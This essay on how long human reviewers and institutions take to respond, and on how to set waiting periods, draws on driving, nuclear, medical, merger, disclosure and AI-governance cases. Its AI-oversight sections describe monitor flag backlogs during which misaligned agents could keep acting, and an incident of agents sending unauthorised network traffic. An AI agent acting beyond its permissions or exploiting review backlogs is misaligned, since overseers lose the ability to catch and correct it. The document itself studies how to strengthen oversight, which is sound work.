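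Someone who reviews an AI agent's proposals may need hours to notice and understand one, but only a moment to press the cancel button.

### Ten seconds at the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars that drive themselves on motorways to wait at least ten seconds after signalling the driver to take over before they begin a controlled stop. It covers systems that steer and control speed, at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks or bad weather, it signals the driver and keeps driving in the meantime. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins the stop, called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with its hazard lights on.

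The regulation uses "emergency manoeuvre" to mean braking as hard as necessary, or swerving, without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent. The car can also begin the controlled stop immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power. These exceptions cover cases in which ten seconds would be too long to wait. Otherwise, the driver has at least ten seconds to respond, and the car stops if they don't.

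At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Under the regulation, braking during the controlled stop should be no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. When a handover is predictable, for instance at a motorway exit, the request to the driver must come early enough for the car to stop before that point.

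The regulation also shortens the noticing stage before any request is made. The car has to keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. It judges availability from at least two signs, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm all this, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it makes a takeover request. Any film on the car's own screen goes off as soon as the request begins, so the driver is normally awake and not watching that screen when the ten seconds start. By contrast, a company that gives a reviewer ten minutes to veto an agent's payment usually doesn't know whether the reviewer is at their desk.

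### Planning for the slowest driver

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Ten seconds is more than three times the mean of those averages, 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Groups with longer averages also had more widely spread individual times. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, while a few people take several times as long as the rest.

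A calculation shows how much the tail matters. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, list one group of older drivers who were reading when an unhurried request came. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has the right kind of tail, these shares of them would miss windows of different lengths:

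| Window | Drivers who would miss it |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% |

A window equal to the average response time would be too short for two drivers in five. Even ten seconds would be too short for about 12 in every thousand, who would depend entirely on the car's ability to stop by itself.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages also leave out participants who never reacted at all, which makes drivers look faster than they are. They add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish how long a window is safe. Repetition also makes drivers look faster. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, but a driver on a real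 motorway may never have had a request before.

Other features of the experiments make drivers look slower than they need to be. People took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them more time, and in one study with a 60-second countdown they took nearly 20 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment without urgency in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The longest is well past the UN limit, but a driver with no reason to hurry may have taken time to adjust the seat first. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Timing reviewers of AI proposals will raise the same problem, because someone who takes two days over a request with a two-day deadline might have been able to finish it in an hour.

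Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded.

Response time depends heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. A warning that was only visual added about 1.4 seconds compared with a sound or a vibration, though few studies tested the warnings. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

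### After the first touch of the pedal

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes deliberately, but the car isn't yet safe at that point. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, and measured time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

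The result shows that a correct response can begin in time but take effect too late. It doesn't test the ten-second rule, because these drivers had a simpler kind of automation that they were supposed to supervise throughout, and many took over without being asked. Nor does it mean that the drivers made things worse, since they tended to step in when the gap was already shrinking.

Liang and colleagues add a buffer to the takeover time. In ten of the experiments they reviewed, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the researchers recommended windows that left another six seconds. Recommended windows in the review ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. If the window is too long, a driver may get the request well before there is any visible reason for it, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues sketch the relationship as an upside-down U, in which results improve as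 the window grows and then slowly get worse, but nobody has yet measured the curve properly.

They would prefer a window that the car adjusts to the driver and the road. International rules may be moving away from fixed numbers more generally. In July the United Nations (2026) received a draft regulation for a wider range of automated driving systems. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Participating countries have six months to object to the draft, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

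### Half an hour in the control room

Nuclear plant operators are trained, on duty and surrounded by alarms, so they should notice trouble at once, but understanding it is harder. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators noticed the trouble quickly, but within about five minutes they had cut the flow from those pumps because an instrument led them to believe there was too much water in the system. This made the accident worse. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and part of the core melted.

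German nuclear rules dealt with this through the 30-minute criterion, which required designers to show that automatic systems could keep the plant safe for 30 minutes after the start of an accident without any manual action. Operators could still do useful things sooner, but the design could not depend on it. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time that a designer must allow before relying on a manual safety action, with separate times for diagnosing the problem and carrying out the steps. It allows more time for diagnosing rarer and more severe accidents, since the crew is less likely to recognise them. It also allows more time for work outside the control room than for flipping a switch inside it.

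For fires, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide NUREG-1852 (2007) compares the time available for an action with the time required to complete it. The *time available* runs until the plant reaches a state the action is meant to prevent, and engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. The *time required* covers detecting the fire, diagnosing what it has damaged, collecting equipment, walking to the right room and doing the job. The plant has to time a real crew performing the action, then leave a margin for whatever the drill can't reproduce, such as smoke or an unusually slow crew. Experts the agency consulted favoured making the time available about twice the demonstrated time.

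Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pump will fail 40 minutes after a fire starts unless someone opens a valve by hand. One crew demonstrates the job in 18 minutes: 3 to notice the fire, 5 to diagnose the fault, 6 to walk to the valve and 4 to turn it. Doubling that time to allow for delays gives 36 minutes, which is within the limit. A second crew takes 13 minutes to diagnose the fault and 26 minutes overall, leaving only 14 minutes to spare for smoke, a jammed door or a second alarm. Averaging the two crews' times would hide how small that margin is. The plant should train the crews better or automate the valve.

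Reactors and moving cars can't be paused while people decide what to do, so their designers have to build in something that keeps them safe in the meantime. Many AI actions are easier to delay safely. A delete command does no damage while it waits in a queue, so whoever sets the delay can make it long enough for a slow reviewer on a bad day.

### Insulin that hasn't acted yet

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many now wear an automated system in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and software adjusts an insulin pump. Rapid-acting insulin starts working in 10 to 20 minutes, peaks after about one to two hours, and lasts three to five hours. The software can therefore make about 48 decisions before a typical four-hour dose wears off.

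Five minutes after a dose of insulin, glucose can still be high even though the body is responding correctly. If the software went only by the latest reading, it would give another dose after each high reading, and the doses would then act together and push glucose dangerously low. Doctors call this *insulin stacking*, and people who inject by hand can do it too.

To prevent stacking, pumps track *insulin on board*, the insulin already given that has yet to act. The software multiplies each past dose by the estimated fraction still unused and adds up the results. Suppose someone takes 4 units at noon, and the unused fraction falls in a straight line to zero over four hours (real pumps often use a curve). At two o'clock, 2 units remain. The person's glucose is 12 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, and each unit lowers glucose by 2, so a correction would normally take 3 units. The pump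 subtracts the 2 on board and recommends 1. Taking all 3 would put 5 units at work, which would lower glucose by 10 and leave it at 2, a level that can cause a seizure.

This depends on the response time being right. If the same person set the pump to assume that insulin lasts only two hours, it would calculate that no insulin was left from noon and recommend the full 3 units.

Some systems also impose a wait. Tandem's Control-IQ gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and only 60% of the calculated amount, but it can reduce or stop background insulin at any five-minute reading. This follows the asymmetric rule from the previous section. The pump can withhold insulin immediately because a mistake there is fairly easy to fix, but it must wait before giving another correction dose because insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered.

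Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system in a trial of 168 people, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. People using it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71% and spent slightly less time with low glucose. Time in range stayed at 59% for those who used a sensor and pump without the automation. Kudva and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on people with type 2 diabetes in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system and from 51% to 52% in the comparison group, and low glucose was rare in both groups. Fast automation can evidently work safely on a body that responds slowly. Neither trial tested the hourly limit separately, so they can't show how much of the safety comes from the wait and how much from the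 record-keeping.

### Four to five half-lives

Doctors have a more general rule for drugs that a patient takes regularly, which is to wait four to five half-lives before judging a dose. A drug's *half-life* is the time the body needs to clear half of it. When a patient starts on a constant dose, the level in the blood climbs until the body clears as much each day as the patient takes, which is called *steady state*. After *n* half-lives, the level has reached 1 − (1/2)ⁿ of its final value. That is 50% after one half-life, 75% after two, 87.5% after three, about 94% after four and about 97% after five, so waiting longer would add little.

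Levothyroxine, which replaces a missing thyroid hormone, has a half-life of about a week, and doctors commonly wait around six weeks before testing the patient's blood and adjusting the dose. A doctor who tested after one week would find about half the eventual level. If they doubled the dose to compensate, the patient's level would eventually be twice what the original dose would have produced, and the original dose may have been right.

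The rule describes the amount of drug in the blood. The effect on the patient can take longer, as it does with many antidepressants. The rule also fails for drugs that saturate the body's means of clearing them. In an emergency, a doctor will give a large first dose to reach the target level sooner, rather than wait a month for the drug to build up.

In both medical cases, the useful wait falls between one action and the next, as with the shocks to Beer's institutions.

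### Fields that ecologists can count once a year

The effects of an action on an ecosystem can take seasons or years to appear. In the late 1990s, companies wanted to sell British farmers crops engineered to survive weedkillers that would kill all the other plants around them. Ecologists worried that fields with hardly any weeds would feed fewer insects and birds. The government and the industry agreed to delay commercial growing until a large trial, the Farm Scale Evaluations, had finished.

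Farmers grew beet, maize and spring oilseed rape in roughly 60 fields per crop. They planted half of each field with the engineered variety and half with a conventional one, and ecologists counted weeds, seeds and insects on both sides. The ecologists published the results in October 2003, after three growing seasons. Engineered beet and rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds than the conventional crops, and fewer of some insects, including butterflies, while engineered maize had more. In March 2004 the government rejected the beet and rape and accepted the maize with conditions. The company behind the maize then withdrew it.

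People learned something from this wait because the ecologists had decided beforehand what to measure. No amount of money or computing would have turned three seasons into one, because most of these weeds set seed once a year and the store of seeds in the soil changes over several years. Even three years was too short to see what happened to bird populations. Part of the comparison was also out of date when ministers received it, because farmers had treated many of the conventional maize fields with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban.

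Natural variation makes ecological change still harder to notice. Suppose a butterfly population shrinks by 5% a year, while weather and chance move each annual count up or down by about 20%. An ecologist fitting a straight line to the counts would need about ten of them to distinguish the decline clearly from the noise. By then, more than a third of the butterflies would be gone. A delay of a few weeks before an action that might harm an ecosystem would give people time to read the plans, but not to see the action's effects. Starting with a few fields does more, because it gives people evidence to use in deciding whether to extend the action.

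### Clearer displays and faster agents

Software designers can try to speed up human reviewers, mainly at the noticing and understanding stages. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new display for following what AI agents have done on long tasks. It cut the average time people took to answer a question about the agents' work from 145 seconds to 90. The test was very small, though, with only eight people, and they got only half the questions right with the older display. If an agent acts every five seconds, it will take 18 actions while its supervisor answers one question with the new display, compared with 29 with the older one.

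At that rate, the supervisor falls further behind with every question, even with the better display. They can keep up only by pausing the agent while they read, so the display shortens the necessary pause but doesn't remove it.

People who understand an AI's actions faster may also understand them less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. The last study tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only how long reviews took would have seen an improvement and could have shortened the delay because of it.

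### Whether extra seconds improve judgement

More time clearly helps people who would otherwise fail to respond at all, as the driving figures show. Once people have enough time to respond, the benefit of extra time depends on how they use it. Drivers with a few seconds to spare check their mirrors and settle into position. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that link longer windows to better driving after the takeover. They also cite several studies in which drivers with short windows or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

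In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an AI assistant and asked them either to create something, such as a slogan, or to give advice, such as improving a reply to a friend. Everyone used the same model, but its answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the delay made little difference to how people used the assistant, but those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though at 20 seconds some became frustrated or doubted that it was reliable.

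The experiment measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they could tell good ones from bad. Even so, it suggests that a visible mandatory delay may lead reviewers to examine a proposal less closely, because they assume the system spent the time thinking carefully. A message such as "held for your review by company rule" might prevent this, but the experiment did not test one.

Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and made them less likely to rely on it blindly. Other work they cite found that slowing people down helped most when the friction was moderate. People skimmed when there was too little, and too much became a burden. In another experiment, a half-second delay on every action led people exploring a dataset to look at less of it and make fewer observations. That delay interrupted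 people in the middle of their own work. A pause seems more likely to help when it comes just before a decision and the person has something specific to check, such as whether the bank details on an invoice match the ones on file.

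## How quickly institutions respond

An institution goes through the same four stages as a driver or a reviewer, but different people usually handle each stage, and a case can wait between them. An inspector may need only an afternoon to recognise that a robot is dangerous, but the order to correct it can still take months because operators report once a quarter and the board that signs orders meets every few weeks. Measuring an institution's response time therefore requires recording the dates on which a case changes hands. The *reporting delay* runs from the event until the institution learns of it. The *time to assess* then runs until staff have established what happened, the *time to decide* until someone with authority orders a response, and the *time to enforce* until the order changes what people or machines do.

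Suppose a warehouse robot injures someone. The operator's quarterly report reaches the agency 28 days later, staff take 30 days to trace the injury to a software fault, the board takes 21 days to order a correction, and operators take 30 days to install it. The whole response takes 109 days, though staff may have worked on the case for only ten of them. More analysts might shorten the assessment by two weeks. More frequent reports would usually save more time, because an event happens on average half a reporting period before the next report. The average wait is about 45 days with quarterly reports and three or four days with weekly ones.

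### Measuring governance lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) proposes indicators of this kind for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. *Observational lag* is the time until their deployment and effects become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

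A response counts as "substantive" if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so an agency can't improve its figures just by making announcements. But counting the start of a formal review seems too generous, since a review can last for years while the robots carry on as before. Also measuring the time to enforcement would correct this.

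Official statistics can miss changes in how people work. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while the staff go on picking and packing. Everyone keeps their job, so employment figures stay the same even if people work fewer hours. Liu therefore wants agencies to report both their response speed and their *coverage*, the share of deployments included in standard reports. If an agency answers every report within ten days but only one warehouse in five sends reports, the ten-day figure applies to only a fifth of warehouses.

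Agencies could also save time by deciding in advance what will trigger a review. Liu gives the example of a rise of more than 20% in robots' operating hours within a year, combined with a fall of more than 10% in workers' hours on the same tasks. These thresholds are untested, and companies could try to stay under them by reclassifying tasks, so Liu wants records that outsiders can audit. Liu proposes trials of the indicators but reports no measured lags.

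### When the next version arrives first

Suppose the company that makes the warehouse robot's software releases a new version every 30 days. By the time the agency's correction is in place on day 109, three newer versions have come out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this condition as

τ_capability < τ_response

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place.

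They add that the inequality alone does not show that safeguards have failed. An existing restriction may already cover the change: if the robot has a mechanical speed limit, a cleverer version can't exceed it. The company can also hold back a new version until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Lag becomes a concern when companies repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain them, and this needs to be investigated case by case.

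If a mandatory waiting period kept versions at least 109 days apart, the agency would keep up, but the company would release about three versions a year instead of twelve. That delay would be hard to justify if most of the twelve only fix small faults.

### 5,000 alerts and 50 reviews a week

The companies that develop frontier models face the same problem internally, since AI agents now do much of their research and engineering. Other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious work for people to examine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them after further automatic filtering.

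One proposal is to measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. OpenAI disclosed these times for one incident. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly 90% of the total time came after the review began, so a faster alarm would have saved little time.

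Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, at a company whose staff can review about 50 a week. Staff would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to review them all. In the meantime, misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could keep acting and set off more flags.

The figure is a warning about capacity, not a forecast. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, as the paper acknowledges, and one discovery might explain hundreds of flags. But even at ten times the usual pace, the last flag would wait ten weeks, not counting the effect of new flags. Anthropic has said that its reviews almost always happen within a week, but that describes normal weeks, and a waiting period based on it would be too short in an emergency. If a company can suspend the agents involved until people catch up, the backlog delays research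 but gives the agents no further chance to do harm.

Review backlogs can also build up from one model to the next. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review specified in advance. They see no reason why checking must always be faster than building. They worry about *review debt*, which accumulates when a company trains or deploys a new model before anyone has adequately assessed important uncertainties about the last one. If building takes four months and checking takes six, a company can build six models in two years while one review team completes at most four reviews.

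A company could shorten the checking time by asking easier questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent body to define a complete review, and want each company to commit in advance to what it must finish before taking the next step.

Assessment can be slow even for people with full access. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents it was training and testing, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A one-week period for staff to object would have been too short in this case, though one incident can't establish how long such assessments usually take.

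### Thirty days for a merger

American merger law ties a waiting period to the government's review. Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before the government could consider whether they would harm competition. Courts were then reluctant to break up the merged firm, even when the merger was unlawful, according to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies notify both agencies of large deals and wait while they review them.

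Under the U.S. Code, the first waiting period in a merger review is 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. The reviewing agencies can end it early. If they do nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends, although the government can still sue later.

An agency that needs longer can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days run out. The companies must then wait up to 30 days after they have substantially complied, so a company that is slow to hand over its documents delays its own deal without using up the agency's time. Only a court can extend this second waiting period against the companies' wishes, though the FTC notes that the two sides may agree to more time.

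Companies sometimes choose a longer wait. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes "pull-and-refile", in which a company withdraws its merger notification and files again within two business days, which restarts the 30-day waiting period. It can do this once without paying another fee. The extra time lets the agency settle its remaining doubts, and the company may avoid a second request.

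In the year to September 2025, the agencies issued only 41 second requests in 1,944 eligible deals, or 2.1%, and the share has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% since 2016. The largest deals are more likely to receive one, and 4 of the 19 worth over $10 billion did.

Merger investigations are also slow. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Akin, found that the 16 publicly known investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 took 9.1 months on average. For most of 2025, the average was above 12 months. These figures include time before the companies filed and omit undisclosed investigations. Seven of the 16 ended in a settlement and the companies abandoned two of the deals, so the extra time often changed the outcome.

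Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of the time saved by extending the delay only for some deals. If 97.9% of deals are delayed 30 days and 2.1% are delayed 9.1 months, the average delay is about 35 days. If every deal went through the long investigation, the average would be about 277 days.

The system came under strain when notifications more than doubled, from 1,637 in 2020 to 3,520 in 2021. Second requests rose only from 48 to 66, so their share fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and to 1.6% the year after. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or the agencies may have been unable to double their number of long investigations and still had only 30 days to choose which deals to investigate. Harmless deals also waited longer, because the agencies ended the wait early for only five deals in 2022, compared with 861 in 2020.

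### Ninety days to repair a flaw

No single agency is responsible for repairing software, so security researchers developed their own waiting period. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them a fixed time to repair it before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, made 90 days the best-known limit. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, when maintainers finish a repair on time, it has usually waited another 30 days after the repair before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. If the deadline passes without a repair, researchers publish by default, which puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave the flaw alone.

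This arrangement assumes that maintainers can repair flaws about as fast as researchers report them. AI upset that balance in 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, preserves the count from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
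|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and repaired about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to repair the remaining flaws even if no new reports arrived. This estimate probably exaggerates the problem, because many reports were still recent in November and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth repairing. The share of reported flaws that had been repaired also doubled, from 6% to 12%, although the number of known, unrepaired flaws tripled.

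The security company VulnCheck (2026) made its own count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw, five months after the project began. It found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more that maintainers had received but that were not confirmed as fixed. By this count, about 9% had been repaired, a little below Anthropic's own figure for November.

Flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming 94% as real. Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck. If it hired more firms, more confirmed flaws would reach maintainers who are already behind. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic says it considers maintainers' existing load when contacting them, which keeps them from being overwhelmed but leaves some flaws unreported for longer.

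Companies with paid staff have responded faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The bottleneck therefore seems to be mainly in projects where few people have time for the work.

Some people in the field want to abandon the 90 days because a flaw may not stay secret for that long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the "Dirty Frag" flaw, which its discoverer had agreed with Linux distributors to keep secret for five days while they prepared repairs. Other people independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. None of the distributors had a repair ready, and Microsoft confirmed within a day that attackers were using the flaw. In the article, Anand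 recommends that software companies treat critical flaws as emergencies and repair them immediately, rather than scheduling them with ordinary work.

That is good advice for a company that can move engineers from other projects, but it is less useful to a project with two volunteers. Publishing the flaw after a week would not give the volunteers more time, and would reveal it to attackers before users can remove it. Keeping it secret for 90 days doesn't protect users either if attackers can find it with the same tools. In that case, helping the volunteers write and test repairs is likely to achieve more than shortening or extending the deadline.

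### More than six years for a European law

Legislatures take the longest to decide. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 21 April 2021. Its most demanding rules, which cover "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, still don't apply.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
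| Member states agree a position | December 2022 | 20 |
| European Parliament agrees a position | June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Parliament and Council sign the law | June 2024 | 38 |
| First prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
| Law applies generally | August 2026 | 63 |
| Main duties for listed high-risk uses | December 2027 | 79 |
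| Main duties for AI in products under other safety laws | August 2028 | 87 |

The original law set the last two dates earlier, at August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. As Liu records, the Union adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before the earlier of the two original deadlines.

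Measured by Liu's test of a changed obligation, the Union's response takes 45 months for the prohibited uses and 79 months for automated hiring. Both periods start with the proposal, so they exclude the time the Commission needed to notice the problem and draft a law.

Some of this time was useful. The 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations, and lawmakers added such rules before they finished. If they had passed the proposal within a year, they would have had to reopen it almost immediately to add them.

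The postponement is harder to defend on those grounds. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities now double about every four months. If that continued, capabilities would double four times during the 16-month delay for listed high-risk uses, a sixteenfold increase. This would not necessarily make the law out of date when it takes effect, because a duty to keep records of an AI system's decisions works for a stronger system too. But until then, companies can deploy the systems it covers without meeting its main requirements for them.

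### Shortening the response

An institution can decide faster if it has *standing powers*, which are powers that the law gave it before the case arose. The merger agencies can stop the clock on a deal within 30 days because Congress settled their authority in 1976. If they had to ask for a new law each time, every deal would close first. (What legal power an agency needs to stop an AI system is a separate question.)

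Institutions don't always use the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, a large bank that collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest. Most of the delay was in deciding, as it was for the American supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank.

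*Embedded evaluators* work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can shorten the reporting delay because they don't have to wait for the company to send them a report. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to such arrangements in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that an evaluator who can only look and warn has less power than a bank supervisor, who can also give orders. They want evaluators to have independent funding, the power to halt certain actions, and a set of steps for raising a concern, with a time limit on each. Without the time limits, a senior manager could leave a warning unanswered for weeks.

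Placing outsiders inside the company may not shorten the assessment. The OpenAI engineers who saw the traffic in May already worked there, and an outsider working beside them might also have missed its significance. Outsiders might be more suspicious, which is part of the case for having them, but nobody has yet shown that they understand such incidents sooner.

Rehearsals can reveal delays that don't appear on an organisation chart. In a drill, staff may find that the only person with authority to shut down a system is on a flight, or that shutting it down takes three hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a power to stop a system unproven until someone has used or tested it, and want independent observers at the tests. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in AI agents' work to see whether the monitors and human reviewers catch them. American airport security similarly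 projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. These tests can also measure how long a response takes, but reviewers who suspect a test may be more alert than usual, so real responses probably take at least that long.

These measures help institutions respond faster, but institutions still need enough time to do so before the action takes effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that authority matters only while information and challenges can still change what happens next. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that an individual reviewer's approval is largely a formality if the reviewer lacks the evidence or time to judge a proposal, or can't change the outcome. For example, an evaluator may have the power to block a model's release but receive the test results on the morning of the launch. The evaluator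 then has time to read only the summary, and must either trust it or block the release without knowing whether there is a problem.

A mandatory review period helps even an evaluator who has real power to refuse approval. That evaluator could withhold approval until the review is finished, but each day of refusal costs the company money, and everyone knows who is causing it. If a rule gives the evaluator three weeks whatever the results look like, they can spend that time on the review without having to justify each extra day to the people waiting to launch.

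## Calculating the length of the wait

Most of the waits described so far are round numbers, such as 48 hours, 30 days or 90 days. An organisation can instead calculate a wait from a few quantities it can measure or estimate. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to propose changes to its drug-ordering rules, such as default doses and allergy warnings, and a small team of pharmacists and doctors reviews the proposals. The numbers for this hospital are illustrative, but real hospitals have this kind of work. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 order sets, which are groups of orders for a particular condition or procedure, and that checking them by hand against current evidence takes a lot of staff time.

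### Step 1: cover the slow responses

The team's response times are lopsided, as drivers' are. Most proposals get an answer the same day, while a few wait for someone to come back from leave. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows the usual bell shape, often fits such data fairly well. It has two parameters, the median and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The window W that covers a chosen share of responses is

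W = median × e^(σz)

where z depends on the share: 1.28 for 90%, 1.645 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. If the median is 6 hours and σ is 1, covering 95% of responses takes 6 × e^1.645, or about 31 hours. A 24-hour window would be too short for 8% of responses, and covering 99% would take 61 hours.

The required wait also depends on the spread of response times. With the same 6-hour median, a team with σ = 0.5 would need 14 hours to cover 95% of its responses, and a team with σ = 1.5 would need 71. A hospital therefore can't set a window from its median response time alone.

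The 95% target is a judgement about how many late reviews the hospital can accept. At eight proposals a day, about 12 a month will still be unreviewed when the window closes. If two people must each approve a change, and their response times are independent, both will respond within a 31-hour window only about 90% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires a window of about 42 hours.

The hospital also needs enough data. If it times 20 responses and takes the slowest as its window, the window has only a 64% chance of being at least as long as the true 95th percentile. With 59 responses, the chance reaches 95%. The hospital should count proposals that nobody ever answered as very slow responses, since dropping them would make the team look faster, as it did with drivers. A team that works only on weekdays needs a window measured in working hours, because a 31-hour window that opens at five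 on Friday afternoon closes at midnight on Saturday.

### Step 2: allow for the queue

The 31-hour figure applies only to the workload the hospital had when it measured. If the agent starts proposing more changes, each one will spend longer in the queue.

Let *a* be the average number of proposals that arrive each day and *m* the average number the team can review in a day. The simplest model of a queue assumes that proposals arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times follow an exponential curve (many short, a few long), and that the team works as a single reviewer and takes proposals in order. The number of proposals a new arrival finds ahead of it then follows a geometric distribution. Adding up that many exponential review times, plus its own, gives another exponential distribution, with rate *m* − *a*. The share of proposals still unreviewed after W days is therefore

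e^(−(m − a)W)

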